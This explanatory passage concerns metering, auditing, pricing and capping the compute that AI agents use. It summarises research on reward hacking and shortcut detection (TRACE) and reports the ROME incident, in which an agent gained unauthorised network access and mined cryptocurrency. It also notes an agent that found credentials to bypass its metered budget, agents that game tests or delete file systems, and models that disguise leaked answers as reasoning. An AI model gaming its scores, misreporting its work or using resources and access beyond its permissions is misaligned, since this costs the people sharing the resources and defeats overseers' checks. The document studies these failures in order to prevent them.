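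When scores come from automated checks, such as software tests, reading the training record more carefully cannot reveal whether the check accepts wrong answers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* for a check that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The training record contains the prompts, the answers, the check's verdicts and anything computed from them. The check can give the same verdicts when every accepted answer is correct as when some are wrong. Training then runs the same way in both cases and produces the same kind of record, so an alarm based only on that record must go off as often when nothing is wrong as when something is.

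Moya and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a small language model replaced digits according to rules. The check covered only the last two digits, and every prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. After training, the check accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a random quarter of accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% were correct. The audits never erred, which made auditing more effective than it might otherwise be. The model had also seen examples of the shortcut before this training began, so gaming was likely.

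Detecting these losses requires information that the score and its record don't contain. A log can record how many machine-hours a result took, and an audit can establish whether the result was worth having.

### Metering use outside the agent's reach

*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) proposes a ledger that separately records resource use, money spent and risk for each event in an agent's run. The separation matters because heavy resource use doesn't reliably mean a high bill, and a cheap action can still be risky. The paper also warns against relying on simple token counts. A coding agent resends much of its earlier work to the model with every request, so the final answer accounts for a small part of the tokens used, and each tool call adds further costs.

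For the software team, the ledger should include machine-hours, disk space and the minutes reviewers spend on each change. Each entry needs the name of the agent and the task, because a monthly total can hide unusual use. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes an alert that goes off only when costs pass $25,000 a month. It catches an overspent budget but misses a thousand unusually expensive queries that a per-query cost limit would have flagged at once.

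The readings should come from the scheduler, the billing system or the operating system, not from the agent's own account of its work. They should also cover every way the agent could access the resource, because an agent tested in *RSIGym* (2026) found credentials that let it bypass its metered budget (see "Capping and isolating the use of compute").

An agent's written output is a poor substitute for such logs. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether language models follow instructions about how to do a job, such as opening 50 files one at a time instead of processing them in a batch. Nine people read the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions without seeing the logs. Their majority verdict identified none of the 15 sessions that had followed the procedure. In a preliminary test, language models judging the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average, where guessing would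 give about 33%. A program that read the logs of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time.

Shin also proves that no reader can recover differences in behaviour that leave no trace in the text. This is narrower than Shin's claim that text can't reveal the difference, since text may still contain useful clues, as the language models' results suggest. The experiment is also limited because the raters weren't experts and Shin is the sole author of both the study and its benchmark.

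The headline finding is harder to interpret. Six models followed the procedure in none of 60 sessions under the default wording, but Shin gives that wording as "check these files", which doesn't ask the models to open the files one by one. With an explicit instruction not to read in batches, compliance ranged from 0% for one model to 100% for two others. Removing the batch tools raised compliance from 0% to 74.7%, so the models' behavior depended heavily on which tools they had.

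Resource use is also hard to judge from finished work, since a reviewer reading a code change can't tell whether the agent tested it once or forty times. The cluster's logs can show this without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran agents on a shared cluster and identified reward hacking from their commands, submitted jobs and messages, without using a language model as judge. Most of the hacking came from one model, which an average across all the models would have obscured.

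### Baselines and use per useful result

A baseline describes resource use under agents the team was satisfied with. It should cover several weeks, to show how much use varies from day to day, and include how long engineers wait for their own tests. The team should also save a copy of the current agents, which may be impossible to recreate later, and a fixed set of typical tasks. If use later changes, the team will need both to find out why.

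The main quantity to track is resource use per unit of true outcome. Suppose that accepted changes rise 20% in a month, from 500 to 600, while machine-hours rise 80%, from 10,000 to 18,000. Machine-hours per accepted change then rise 50%, from 20 to 30. At the old rate, 600 changes would have taken 12,000 hours, so the increase in accepted changes does not account for the other 6,000. A chart of accepted changes alone would show the 20% increase but not the extra hours.

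The choice of outcome to measure can determine whether a loss is detected. In the earlier example of five coding agents, trivial changes came to make up half of those that passed the tests. Machine-hours per wanted change rose from 20 to 24, even though machine-hours per passing change fell from 20 to 12.

Even the number of accepted changes is unreliable if overloaded reviewers approve changes they would once have rejected (see "Measuring and allocating human review"). The team could instead count changes that remain in the product after a month, but it would then learn of problems a month late.

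The ratio can also stay steady while test runs move from quiet hours to busy ones, so the team needs data on the engineers' waiting times as well.

### How many results to audit

In an audit, someone carefully checks a sample of results against what the team wanted, using the resource log. The sample has to be random, because checking only suspicious results would miss any fault that looks normal. The agent must have no way of knowing which results are in the sample.

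If a share f of results has a hidden fault that auditors always recognise, the chance that n random audits all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty result, this must be no more than 0.05. When f is 5%, that requires at least 59 audits. The two reviewers in the example can together read 40 changes a day with care, so 59 audits would take about a day and a half of their time.

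| Share of results with the fault | Audits if auditors recognise every fault | Days of review | Audits if auditors recognise 80% of faults | Days of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.7 | 36 | 0.9 |
| 5% | 59 | 1.5 | 74 | 1.9 |
| 1% | 299 | 7.5 | 373 | 9.3 |

Spread over 20 working days, 59 audits come to about three a day, or 7% of the reviewers' time. This works as long as the agents stay the same throughout the month. After an update, the count has to start again, because audits of the old agents provide little evidence about the new ones. If the auditor has to study logs or rerun tests, audits take longer than ordinary reviews and the figures in the table are too low.

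If 59 audits find nothing, the team has good evidence that the fault affects fewer than 5% of results, but a rarer fault could easily remain. If three of the 59 audits find the fault, the estimated share is about 5%, but this estimate is rough, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 14%.

The team can plant faults in the sample to estimate how many its auditors overlook. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents by building known shortcuts into test environments, so that a program can determine for certain whether an agent took one.

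Automated monitors cost much less than human auditors. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector that uses a language model to inspect training runs. The detector averaged 1.67 million tokens per run, which cost about five cents. A team could use such a monitor to check everything its auditors don't have time to review, but the team would still need random human audits to learn how often the monitor is wrong.

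### Finding the cause

When machine-hours per accepted change rise from 20 to 30, the agents may be gaming the score, but the cause may also be harder tasks, a side effect or a mistake. Experiments that change one thing at a time can separate these explanations.

The team should first run the old and new agents on the saved tasks under the same conditions. Suppose the old agents use 20 machine-hours per useful change and the new ones use 24. Because the tasks are identical, the extra four hours come from the agents. The other six hours of the increase appear only in live work, which suggests that the current tasks are harder or that something else in the live system has changed, such as the tests becoming less reliable.

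Next, the team can train several copies of the same starting model on the same tasks, giving the test results full weight in the reward for some copies and half weight for others. It also measures the starting model, which has had no training on the score. The team needs several copies at each weight because training runs with identical settings can produce different habits. If machine-hours per useful change average 20 for the starting model, 22 at half weight and 24 at full weight, training on the score is probably responsible for the increase.

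That still doesn't rule out a side effect, so the last experiment is to remove the habit and check whether the score drops, as with the temporary files earlier. Suppose the logs show that the agents rerun the whole test suite until an unreliable test happens to pass. If the team blocks the reruns and fewer changes pass, the reruns were raising the score.

| Explanation | New agents compared with old, on the same tasks | More weight on the score in training | Behaviour removed |
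|---|---|---|---|
| Harder tasks | Same use | No consistent effect | No such behaviour to remove |
| Proxy gaming | Higher use | Use tends to rise | Score falls |
| Side effect | Higher use | Use may rise, fall or stay the same | Score stays the same |
| Mistake that lowers the score | Higher use | Use tends to fall | Score rises |

Several causes can operate at once, and retraining a large model several times to explain the waste may cost more than the waste itself. A team that can't afford to retrain can still compare the agents on saved tasks and block the suspicious behaviour, neither of which requires training.

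### Detecting shortcuts from reasoning effort

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) used a similar comparison to study models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They planted loopholes in mathematics and coding tasks. In one mathematics version, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In another, the checker accepted any negative number. The researchers counted a response as a hack if it earned the reward with the loophole in place but failed without it, for example when they replaced the disguised answer with a wrong one.

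A model that takes a shortcut may still write plausible reasoning. Some of the trained models worked through a problem, reached a wrong result and then presented the leaked answer as a correction. The researchers' detection method, TRACE, therefore measures how much of its reasoning a model needs to earn the reward, regardless of the reasoning's content. It cuts the reasoning off at various points, makes the model answer immediately and records the average reward at each point. A model that is solving the problem usually needs most of its reasoning, while one that is using a leaked answer can earn the reward almost from the start.

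The TRACE score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning kept, so a high score means little effort. The method flags a response whose score exceeds the model's average score before training.

The accuracy figures are F1 scores, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks the method finds. An F1 of 1 is perfect. In one test on a single trained model, TRACE scored close to 1.0 in mathematics, and a larger language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.7. In coding, TRACE reached 0.6, while the larger model stayed below 0.1.

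An operator would want separate rates for false alarms and missed hacks, which F1 doesn't give. An F1 of 0.6 could mean that TRACE finds every hack but only 43% of its flags are right, or that every flag is right but TRACE misses 57% of the hacks. The first case would take a team with two reviewers much more time, but the second would be more dangerous.

TRACE may also raise false alarms if training makes a model write long reasoning for easy problems, and it becomes less sensitive if the original model already takes shortcuts. The tests used artificial loopholes that were simpler than many real ones. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalising high TRACE scores during training would teach the model to hide its shortcuts, but they didn't test this.

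TRACE's main limitation for shared resources is that it measures effort within one answer, not the machine-hours behind it. An agent that solves a problem honestly but runs forty unnecessary tests could get a low TRACE score. TRACE can help explain why an agent's reward has risen, but the team still needs to meter the agent's resource use separately.

### The ROME incident

ROME is an open-source agent for programming and similar work, built by developers with backing from Alibaba. Their paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that the first sign of the agent's unexpected use of compute came from security monitoring rather than training curves. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

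The team at first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several runs, so the team compared the times of the alerts with its system records and reinforcement learning logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent had started the actions that produced it. The agent had gained unauthorised network access and had also diverted graphics processors from training to mining.

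This is good evidence that the agent's actions caused the traffic, since the timing matches the logs. It is weaker evidence about why the agent acted that way. The developers report that the prompts contained no request for mining and that the tasks didn't require it. They also say that a program could verify the outcomes of their reinforcement-learning tasks, and that they kept the test files from the agent until evaluation. Mining cryptocurrency wouldn't help code pass those tests, so there is no apparent way it could have raised the task reward.

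On this evidence, the mining was a side effect that appeared during training, not proxy gaming. The account doesn't include the experiments that would confirm this, such as blocking the mining and checking whether the reward changed. It also doesn't compare the agent with the same model before reinforcement learning, so readers can't tell from it how far that training was responsible.

The developers call the behaviours "instrumental side effects" of tool use under reinforcement learning. An instrumental action is normally a step towards a further goal, but the developers don't identify one that the mining served. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected the incident to the theory that powerful AI systems would seek survival and real-world power whatever their final aims. The incident is compatible with that theory, but the developers report no test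 of it.

The developers say the mining took compute away from training and raised costs, but their description of the incident doesn't give the number of processors, the hours or the money involved. To measure the loss, they would need to compare the processor time for each episode, including any processes left running afterwards, with the usual processor time for episodes on the same tasks without mining.

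## Charging an agent for the resources it uses

Once a team can measure the processor time each episode uses, it can subtract a charge for that time from the agent's reward. The resource price is the charge per unit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding unscored attributes fixed would forbid the agent from using any of the engineers' spare compute, whereas a price allows some use, but only when the extra reward exceeds the charge.

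### From a limit to a price

A team often knows how much compute it can spare, but not how many points of reward a machine-hour is worth. It can therefore start from a limit and let training find the price. Write R(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns, C(π) for its average use of the resource, and d for the limit. The constrained decision problem is to

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

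The usual method introduces a price p, which can't be negative, and replaces the problem with a single expression:

R(π) − p(C(π) − d).

Suppose an opponent sets p to make this expression as small as possible. If the policy uses more than d, the opponent can make the expression arbitrarily low by raising p. If the policy stays within d, the opponent can do no better than set p to zero, which leaves R(π). The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one that earns the most reward while using no more than d.

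At any given price, the term pd is the same for every policy, so the agent only has to maximise R(π) − pC(π), its reward minus p times its use. After each round of training, the team moves the price as the opponent would, in proportion to the overrun:

p ← max(0, p + η(use − d)),

where η sets the size of the step. Suppose d is 100 machine-hours, η is 0.01 and the price starts at 0. If the agent uses 120 hours in the first round, the price rises to 0.20. A round of 105 hours raises it to 0.25, and a round of 98 lowers it to 0.23. The price settles only when use matches the limit, or at zero if the agent stays below the limit without any charge.

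### Choosing how many tests to run

Suppose an agent has to pass a test that succeeds half the time, whatever the quality of the code. It decides in advance how many runs to launch in parallel, and earns 1 point if at least one passes. With n runs, the chance of a pass is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, so the nth run adds 0.5ⁿ. Every run adds something, so an agent that isn't charged for runs will launch as many as the system allows.

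With a charge of 0.1 per run, the agent stops after three runs. The third run adds 0.125, which is more than the charge, but a fourth would add only 0.0625.

| Runs | Chance of a pass | Added by the last run | Reward at 0.1 a run | Reward if the total charge stops at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
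| 4 | 0.938 | 0.063 | 0.538 | 0.638 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | 0.699 |

The last column shows a problem with capping the total charge, which designers sometimes do so that the charge from one long episode doesn't outweigh the rest of the reward. With the cap used here, runs after the third add nothing to the charge, so the agent goes back to launching as many as it can.

Even without a cap, the price only reduces the gaming. With three runs, the agent still has an 87.5% chance of passing a test that should have given the team no information. A price between 0.25 and 0.5 would limit the agent to one run, and a price above 0.5 would stop it from testing at all.

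The example also shows a problem with the update rule. Suppose the team wants an average of 2.5 runs. The price then moves towards 0.125, where the agent is indifferent between two runs and three. The agent launches three runs just below that price and two just above it, so the price keeps moving back and forth across 0.125. The agent averages about 2.5 runs over many rounds, but the version the team saves at the end may be one that always launches three.

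### Moving the cost elsewhere

An agent that is charged for one resource has a reason to use another that is free. Suppose the agent in the example can skip the tests and ask a reviewer to check the change, which gets it accepted 80% of the time and takes 15 minutes. With no charge for compute, three or more test runs give a better chance of acceptance than the reviewer does. At a charge of 0.1 per run, the agent can expect at most 0.575 points from testing, so it asks the reviewer and expects 0.8. If those 15 minutes are worth 0.5 points to the team, the team gets 0.3 from this choice instead of the 0.575 it would have got from the tests, even though the agent uses less compute. To reverse the choice, the team has to charge more than 0.225 for the reviewer's time, which it can do only if someone records that time.

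Charging for compute can also discourage useful work while leaving trivial work worthwhile. In the earlier example of five coding agents, a change that the team wants takes 20 machine-hours to test and a trivial one takes four, but each adds one point to the score. At any price above 0.05 points per machine-hour, the charge for testing a wanted change exceeds the point it earns. For a trivial change, this happens only above 0.25. Between those prices, an agent that maximises its reward submits only trivial changes. The charge encourages the agent to use less compute for each point, but if the score can't distinguish useful work from padding, the team has to correct that as well.

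Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues that an agent can satisfy every constraint on its costs and still exploit a faulty reward. In Singha's simulation, agents crossed a grid containing traps that gave a misleading reward. A constrained learning method entered the traps about 4,300 times in the last 100 episodes, as often as an ordinary method. This evidence is weak because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The paper's own method has 10 trap visits in one table and 274 in another, for the same grid size.

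DeepSeek's (2026) report on its language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash describes a training method that leaves room for substitution on a larger scale. Teams of agents divide up a programming task, and their reward includes a bonus for delegating and communicating and a penalty for delay. The penalty depends on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, so work that a teammate does alongside that chain does not increase it. For example, five agents that each process 40,000 tokens at the same time could receive a smaller penalty than one agent that processes 100,000, though together they process twice as many.

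On a benchmark of 172 programming tasks, the teams succeeded in 30% of attempts within eight hours, and single agents in 20%. DeepSeek calls these results preliminary and compares the two arrangements at equal deadlines, not equal computation. A user waiting for an answer may accept more computation in exchange for a higher success rate by the deadline, but someone who shares the cluster with the agents would need to know the total computation used.

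### A robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a penalty for resource use on a simulated cleaning robot. The robot's world has 25 cells, four with dirt and one with a disposal bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The proxy reward counts the cells that a cheap sensor doesn't read as dirty, so picking up dirt and covering it each add a point. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

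One robot trained on the proxy, with small extra rewards that guided it around the grid. The other trained the same way but lost 2 points whenever it covered dirt, and 2 points if it ended the 40-step episode still carrying some. Osei kept these penalties fixed instead of adjusting them to meet a limit. The second robot gained 1 point and lost 2 each time it covered dirt, so it scored higher by leaving the dirt alone.

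| | Without the price | With the price |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward at the end (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Dirt delivered to the bin (of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Times the robot covered dirt | 2 | 0 |

Osei reports one final run for each robot and doesn't say how many random seeds the training used. The paper uses 20 random layouts, but only to compare two policies that Osei wrote by hand.

The priced robot left two units of dirt uncleaned. Osei attributes this to inefficient navigation and says the robot neither hid nor abandoned any dirt. However, the paper's accounts record one charge against this robot, and the robot covered nothing, so it must have finished the episode still holding a unit.

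The timing of the charge may have contributed. The learning algorithm gives rewards and charges 5% less weight for each step they are in the future, so a 2-point charge 14 steps away counts as about 0.98 points, less than the 1 point the robot earns immediately for picking up the dirt. This calculation ignores the small guiding rewards, and Osei doesn't test the explanation. Still, any team that charges an agent at the end of a long task could have the same problem.

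The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the price. The priced robot trained for 800 episodes and the unpriced one for 500. Osei describes demonstrations of honest cleaning only for the priced robot, where they made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, the program accidentally overwrote the demonstrations during training, and the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the unpriced one, so the price alone may not have been enough.

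Osei also proves that, in this small world, the gain in the proxy over an episode equals the number of units delivered plus the number of charged events. A hard limit of K charged events would therefore keep the true reward within K points of the proxy gain. The proof depends on the robot handling one unit at a time. The published figures also don't quite fit the proof, since both robots end on 23 on what should be the same layout, but their recorded gains are 2 and 3.

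A toy experiment can show that a simple learner finds a shortcut without help, and that charging for the shortcut during training can remove it. Osei knew both shortcuts in advance and wrote the charge to match them. A team that doesn't know what its agent is using up can't write such a charge, and results from one layout can't be used to estimate how often the method would work.

### Charging for the length of reasoning

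Each token of a language model's written reasoning takes computation to produce, and tokens are easy to count, so they are convenient to charge for. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems with a limit on average response length, and adjusted the price with the update rule above. They limited the average so that hard problems could take more tokens than easy ones.

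A charge proportional to length minus budget created a new way to game the reward, because a response below the budget earned a bonus. Liu and colleagues found that this drove the model towards extremely short responses, so they charged only for tokens above the budget. They also capped the rate, because a high enough rate makes a short wrong answer score better than a long correct one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, for example, a correct response of 4,000 tokens is 2,000 over. If the rate is more than 1 per 2,000 excess tokens, that response scores below the zero that a short wrong answer gets.

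*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used the same update and also charged only for excess length. Its reward is +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the charge can't take it below −1. This limit keeps a long right answer from scoring worse than a wrong one, but it also means that wrong answers are never charged, however long they are.

The table gives averages over each group's mathematics tests. "Before" is the model that they started from.

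| Experiment | Target length | Tokens before | Tokens after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 | 5,176 | 2,462 | 51.1% | 50.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-1.5B | 1,500 | 9,940 | 2,914 | 46.7% | 44.6% |
| Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-1.5B | 4,000 | 15,727 | 5,873 | 33.1% | 33.9% |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 12,000 | 19,553 | 14,428 | 75.5% | 74.6% |
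| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 8,000 | 19,553 | 12,042 | 75.5% | 70.1% |

The savings are large, but both abstracts overstate the results. Liu and colleagues write that their method "preserves or improves" accuracy, though both averages fell. On the AIME competition problems, accuracy fell by 4.0 and 5.8 points. Li and colleagues claim a 60% reduction in tokens across their two models, but only the smaller model achieved that. The larger one used 26% fewer tokens with a loss of about one point in accuracy, and 38% fewer with a loss of 5.5 points.

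Part of the saving comes from training itself. When Liu and colleagues trained the same two models without a length charge, responses still shrank to 3,484 and 4,892 tokens. With the charge, they were a further 29% and 40% shorter. Average accuracy was about two points higher with the charge for one model and practically unchanged for the other.

In all five rows, the average length on the tests exceeds the target. The limit applied to the training problems, and nothing adjusts the penalty once training ends. A team that trains its agents to use an average of 100 machine-hours can't assume that they will stay within that average on harder work.

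Li and colleagues also found that the trained models used fewer phrases that signal reflection, such as those announcing a rethink. They regard the lost phrases as redundant. That is plausible for the small model, whose accuracy rose slightly, but training under the strictest target may also have removed some useful checking. If a coding agent stopped checking its own work, reviewers would have more checking to do.

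*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) makes a related criticism of simple charges, reporting that adding a length penalty to a reward for correct answers often lowers accuracy, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem. In *Just Enough Thinking*, Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025) instead charged more for tokens on problems the model usually solved and less on those it usually failed. They report that this halved token use on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without a significant drop in performance. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) sets a minimum level of performance and shortens the length budget as long as the model meets that minimum. This suits a team that knows what quality it needs but not how many tokens that should take.

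DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lets the user choose the trade-off between accuracy and token use. During training, each prompt included an effort level from 1 to 100, and the charge per token fell exponentially as the level rose. Going from level 25 to level 100 raised average accuracy on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and took roughly 2.5 times as many tokens. Levels between 60 and 80 kept most of level 100's accuracy with less than half the tokens. The total charge has a cap, like the one in the example of the unreliable test, and DeepSeek acknowledges that extra tokens add nothing to the charge once a response reaches the cap.

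### Charging for crashes and other harmful steps

Some damage is easier to detect than to measure. DeepSeek reports that agents in training deleted critical programs, broke system files and sometimes removed the whole file system of the isolated environment they worked in. If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the whole trajectory (the agent's sequence of actions) as a failure and sends what it calls a "repercussion" signal to the training system.

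The report covers this in one sentence. It doesn't specify how large the signal is or how it enters the reward, and it doesn't compare crash rates with and without it. The idea is sensible because an agent that passes its tests and then crashes the machine no longer gets credit for the tests. But a crash is only the last stage of depletion. An agent that leaves the disk 95% full would not trigger the signal, and the next agent to write a file might be blamed for the crash.

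The closest measured evidence comes from *RLVP* (2026), which rewards the outcome of a task and separately penalises harmful steps. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold, averaged over five training runs of a 4-billion-parameter model. The model also took about three times as many productive actions, so the drop didn't come from doing less. However, it almost never completed a task with or without the penalty, so the result doesn't show whether a capable agent would keep its success rate. On simpler system-administration and customer-service tasks, agents kept a high success rate and broke the rules in almost no episodes.

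Penalties can also suppress useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied agents that do favours for one team at the expense of an absent team. A penalty cut the share of "trap favours" that harmed the absent team from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also cut the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the success rate of the teams that asked for help fell by the same amount. The paper suggests that automatic feedback about the errors an action causes downstream can help agents find a safer way to do the favour instead of refusing it.

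### Penalties for effects that nobody listed

All these charges require someone to name the resource or the event. Researchers have also tried to penalise side effects in general by measuring how far an action changes what is possible afterwards. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes two such measures, Krakovna and colleagues' relative reachability and Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation.

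Relative reachability compares the state s that follows the agent's action with a baseline state b, usually the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing. Write reach(x, y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for impossible to 1 for immediate. The penalty is

the average over all states y of max(0, reach(b, y) − reach(s, y)).

The agent is penalized for every state that has become harder to reach. Suppose an agent that needs disk space can either delete or compress the only copy of a colleague's test data. If the data exist in half of all possible states, and the measure ignores how long it takes to reach a state, deletion makes half the states unreachable and the penalty is 0.5, even if nobody has told the agent that the data matter. Compression is reversible, so its penalty is 0.

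This measure has a serious gap when applied to a shared cluster. An agent that takes 160 machine-hours from the engineers today leaves the machines as they were, and every arrangement of the cluster is still reachable tomorrow, so the penalty is close to zero unless the state description records that the engineers missed their release. Relative reachability is much better suited to penalizing damage and the exhaustion of stocks than to penalizing an agent for diverting capacity from other users. It is also impractical to compute exactly when there are too many states to list.

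Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals, which may have nothing to do with the task. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the total reward the agent could expect on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty is

the average over the goals i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|,

and the designers subtract some multiple of it from the ordinary reward. The reasoning is that an action with large effects on many arbitrary goals probably has a large effect on what people care about too.

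The formula ignores the sign of a change, so it penalizes the agent for gaining power as well as losing it. Suppose doing nothing leaves 10 points attainable on each of two goals. Deleting the data lowers the first to 4 and leaves the second at 10, while seizing extra machines raises them to 14 and 12. The average change is 3 in both cases, so both actions get the same penalty. Relative reachability would not penalize seizing the machines if doing so made no state harder to reach.

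The same rule penalizes a helpful action that opens up new possibilities as much as a harmful one that closes them. The penalty also depends on the auxiliary goals, and if none of them requires the cluster, the agent can use it up without penalty. Both measures concern what the agent can do, which can differ from what the engineers can do when the agent has privileged access. If the multiple is too large, the best policy is to do nothing, which never incurs a penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* addresses this problem by adjusting the multiple during operation, and claims formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

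The choice of baseline causes further failures. If the agent compares the world's current state with its starting state, the agent is penalized for changes that other people make, as *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) points out. A coding agent could then reduce its penalty by blocking its colleagues' work. If the agent compares the world with one in which it had never acted, it can be penalized repeatedly for a single action. It may also gain by undoing its own good work, for example by fixing a fault, collecting the reward and then reintroducing the fault.

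A stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. That 2025 paper adopts it because it charges once for each effect and never charges for inaction. But an agent that has started a runaway job is not charged for letting it continue, because the job would also have continued if the agent had done nothing. The agent therefore has to be charged when it launches the job, which requires a good forecast of what the job will do.

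### Meters and rare overruns

When a team can name the resource, charging the agent directly for using it is simpler and easier to check than a general penalty. The charge works only as well as the team can measure use, because training will favour any way of using the resource that goes uncharged. A flat price per machine-hour is also the same at quiet times as at busy ones, unlike the congestion tolls in "Several agents drawing on one resource".

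Even with a perfect meter, a limit on average use permits rare but very large overruns. If 99 tasks take 90 machine-hours each and one takes 1,090, the average is exactly 100, so the update rule doesn't change the price. Yet that one task needs more than the whole cluster supplies in a day. The team could discourage such overruns by charging extra for hours beyond, say, 200 on a single task. But an agent will still overrun whenever the reward is high enough, so a team that can't tolerate even one overrun of that size needs a quota.

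## Capping and isolating the use of compute

A penalty for using resources changes which behaviour earns an agent the most reward, so it works only to the extent that the agent has learned to respond to it. A quota doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, because the scheduler stops a job at the limit whether the agent that launched it was gaming its score, making a mistake or doing useful work.

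Operators of shared computers use three other kinds of limit. Admission control determines whether a job may start. Isolation keeps one job's failures from affecting other jobs. Priority classes determine which job runs first when two need the same processor.

| Limit | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quota on machine-hours | Diversion beyond the limit | Congestion at busy times | Unused shares sit idle, and stopped jobs lose their work |
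| Quota on disk or memory | Damage from one job filling the disk or memory | Diversion of processor time | Jobs that need more space fail |
| Admission control | Congestion from too many jobs at once | Diversion, if one agent fills every opening | Jobs wait, and some capacity stays free |
| Isolation | Damage that spreads between jobs | Diversion and congestion | Memory, start-up time and fewer jobs per machine |
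| Priority classes | Delays to urgent jobs | Congestion among jobs of equal priority | Background jobs finish late |

DeepSeek uses all of these on DSec, the platform where its agents train and take tests. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit of nearly 160 machines that runs about three million sandboxes a day. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where an agent can edit files and run programs. The report is a company's account of its own system, and its evidence ranges from measurements on a test cluster to individual incidents.

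### What a quota does to the five coding agents

In the software team example, each of the five agents used 160 machine-hours a day before it began submitting trivial changes, and 192 afterwards. Suppose the scheduler now caps each agent at 160 machine-hours a day.

A trivial change takes four machine-hours to test and a wanted one takes 20, but each earns one point. An agent that maximises its score under the quota therefore tests its eight trivial changes first, which leaves enough time for only six of its eight wanted ones.

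| Per day, all five agents | No quota | Quota of 160 machine-hours each |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that pass the tests (the score) | 80 | 70 |
| Changes that the team wants | 40 | 30 |
| Machine-hours the agents use | 960 | 760 |
| Machine-hours left for the engineers | 40 | 240 |
| Wanted changes that reviewers read with care | 20 | 17 |

The quota gives the engineers back the 200 hours they need, but the team gets fewer wanted changes than before. If an agent could find enough trivial changes, it would test 40 of them a day and no wanted ones. A second quota, of eight submissions a day per agent, would make it pointless to pad submissions with trivial changes, because each would take a place that a wanted change could fill. But both kinds would still earn the same point, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the wanted ones.

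A quota limits how much compute an agent uses, regardless of what the compute is for. For example, the cryptocurrency mining in the ROME incident would have counted as ordinary processor time.

Agents can also congest the cluster while staying within a daily quota. A cluster that supplies 1,000 machine-hours a day has about 42 machines. If each of the five agents starts tests on ten machines at ten in the morning, they fill the cluster, though none is near its daily quota. To prevent this, the team has to limit how many machines an agent can hold at once.

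An agent could also multiply its allowance by launching helpers if each helper had a separate quota. On DSec, an authorised agent can create a subproject with part of its own project's quota, but the subproject can't exceed the parent project's limits.

### Limits on disk space and running time

Some quotas exist because agents make simple mistakes. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models that had to produce an input that crashes a program with a known flaw. In a preliminary run, the smallest model entered a loop that filled the disk. The researchers then made most of the file system read-only and capped two temporary storage areas at 8 and 2 gigabytes. Filling the disk did not help solve the task, so there is no sign of gaming.

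They also stopped every run after two hours, which caused some runs to fail. On the four harder tasks, the newest full-precision model hit the time limit in seven of its 12 runs and succeeded in four. A compressed version of the same model, which produced 41.5 tokens a second instead of 23.3, hit the limit in three runs and succeeded in eight.

Only two of the four missing successes needed the extra speed. At the slower rate, those two runs would have taken about 7,900 and 7,700 seconds just to produce their tokens, over the limit of 7,200. The other two finished well within the limit and succeeded because the model tried a different input. On the six easier tasks, the compressed version did worse, succeeding in 13 of 18 runs compared with 17.

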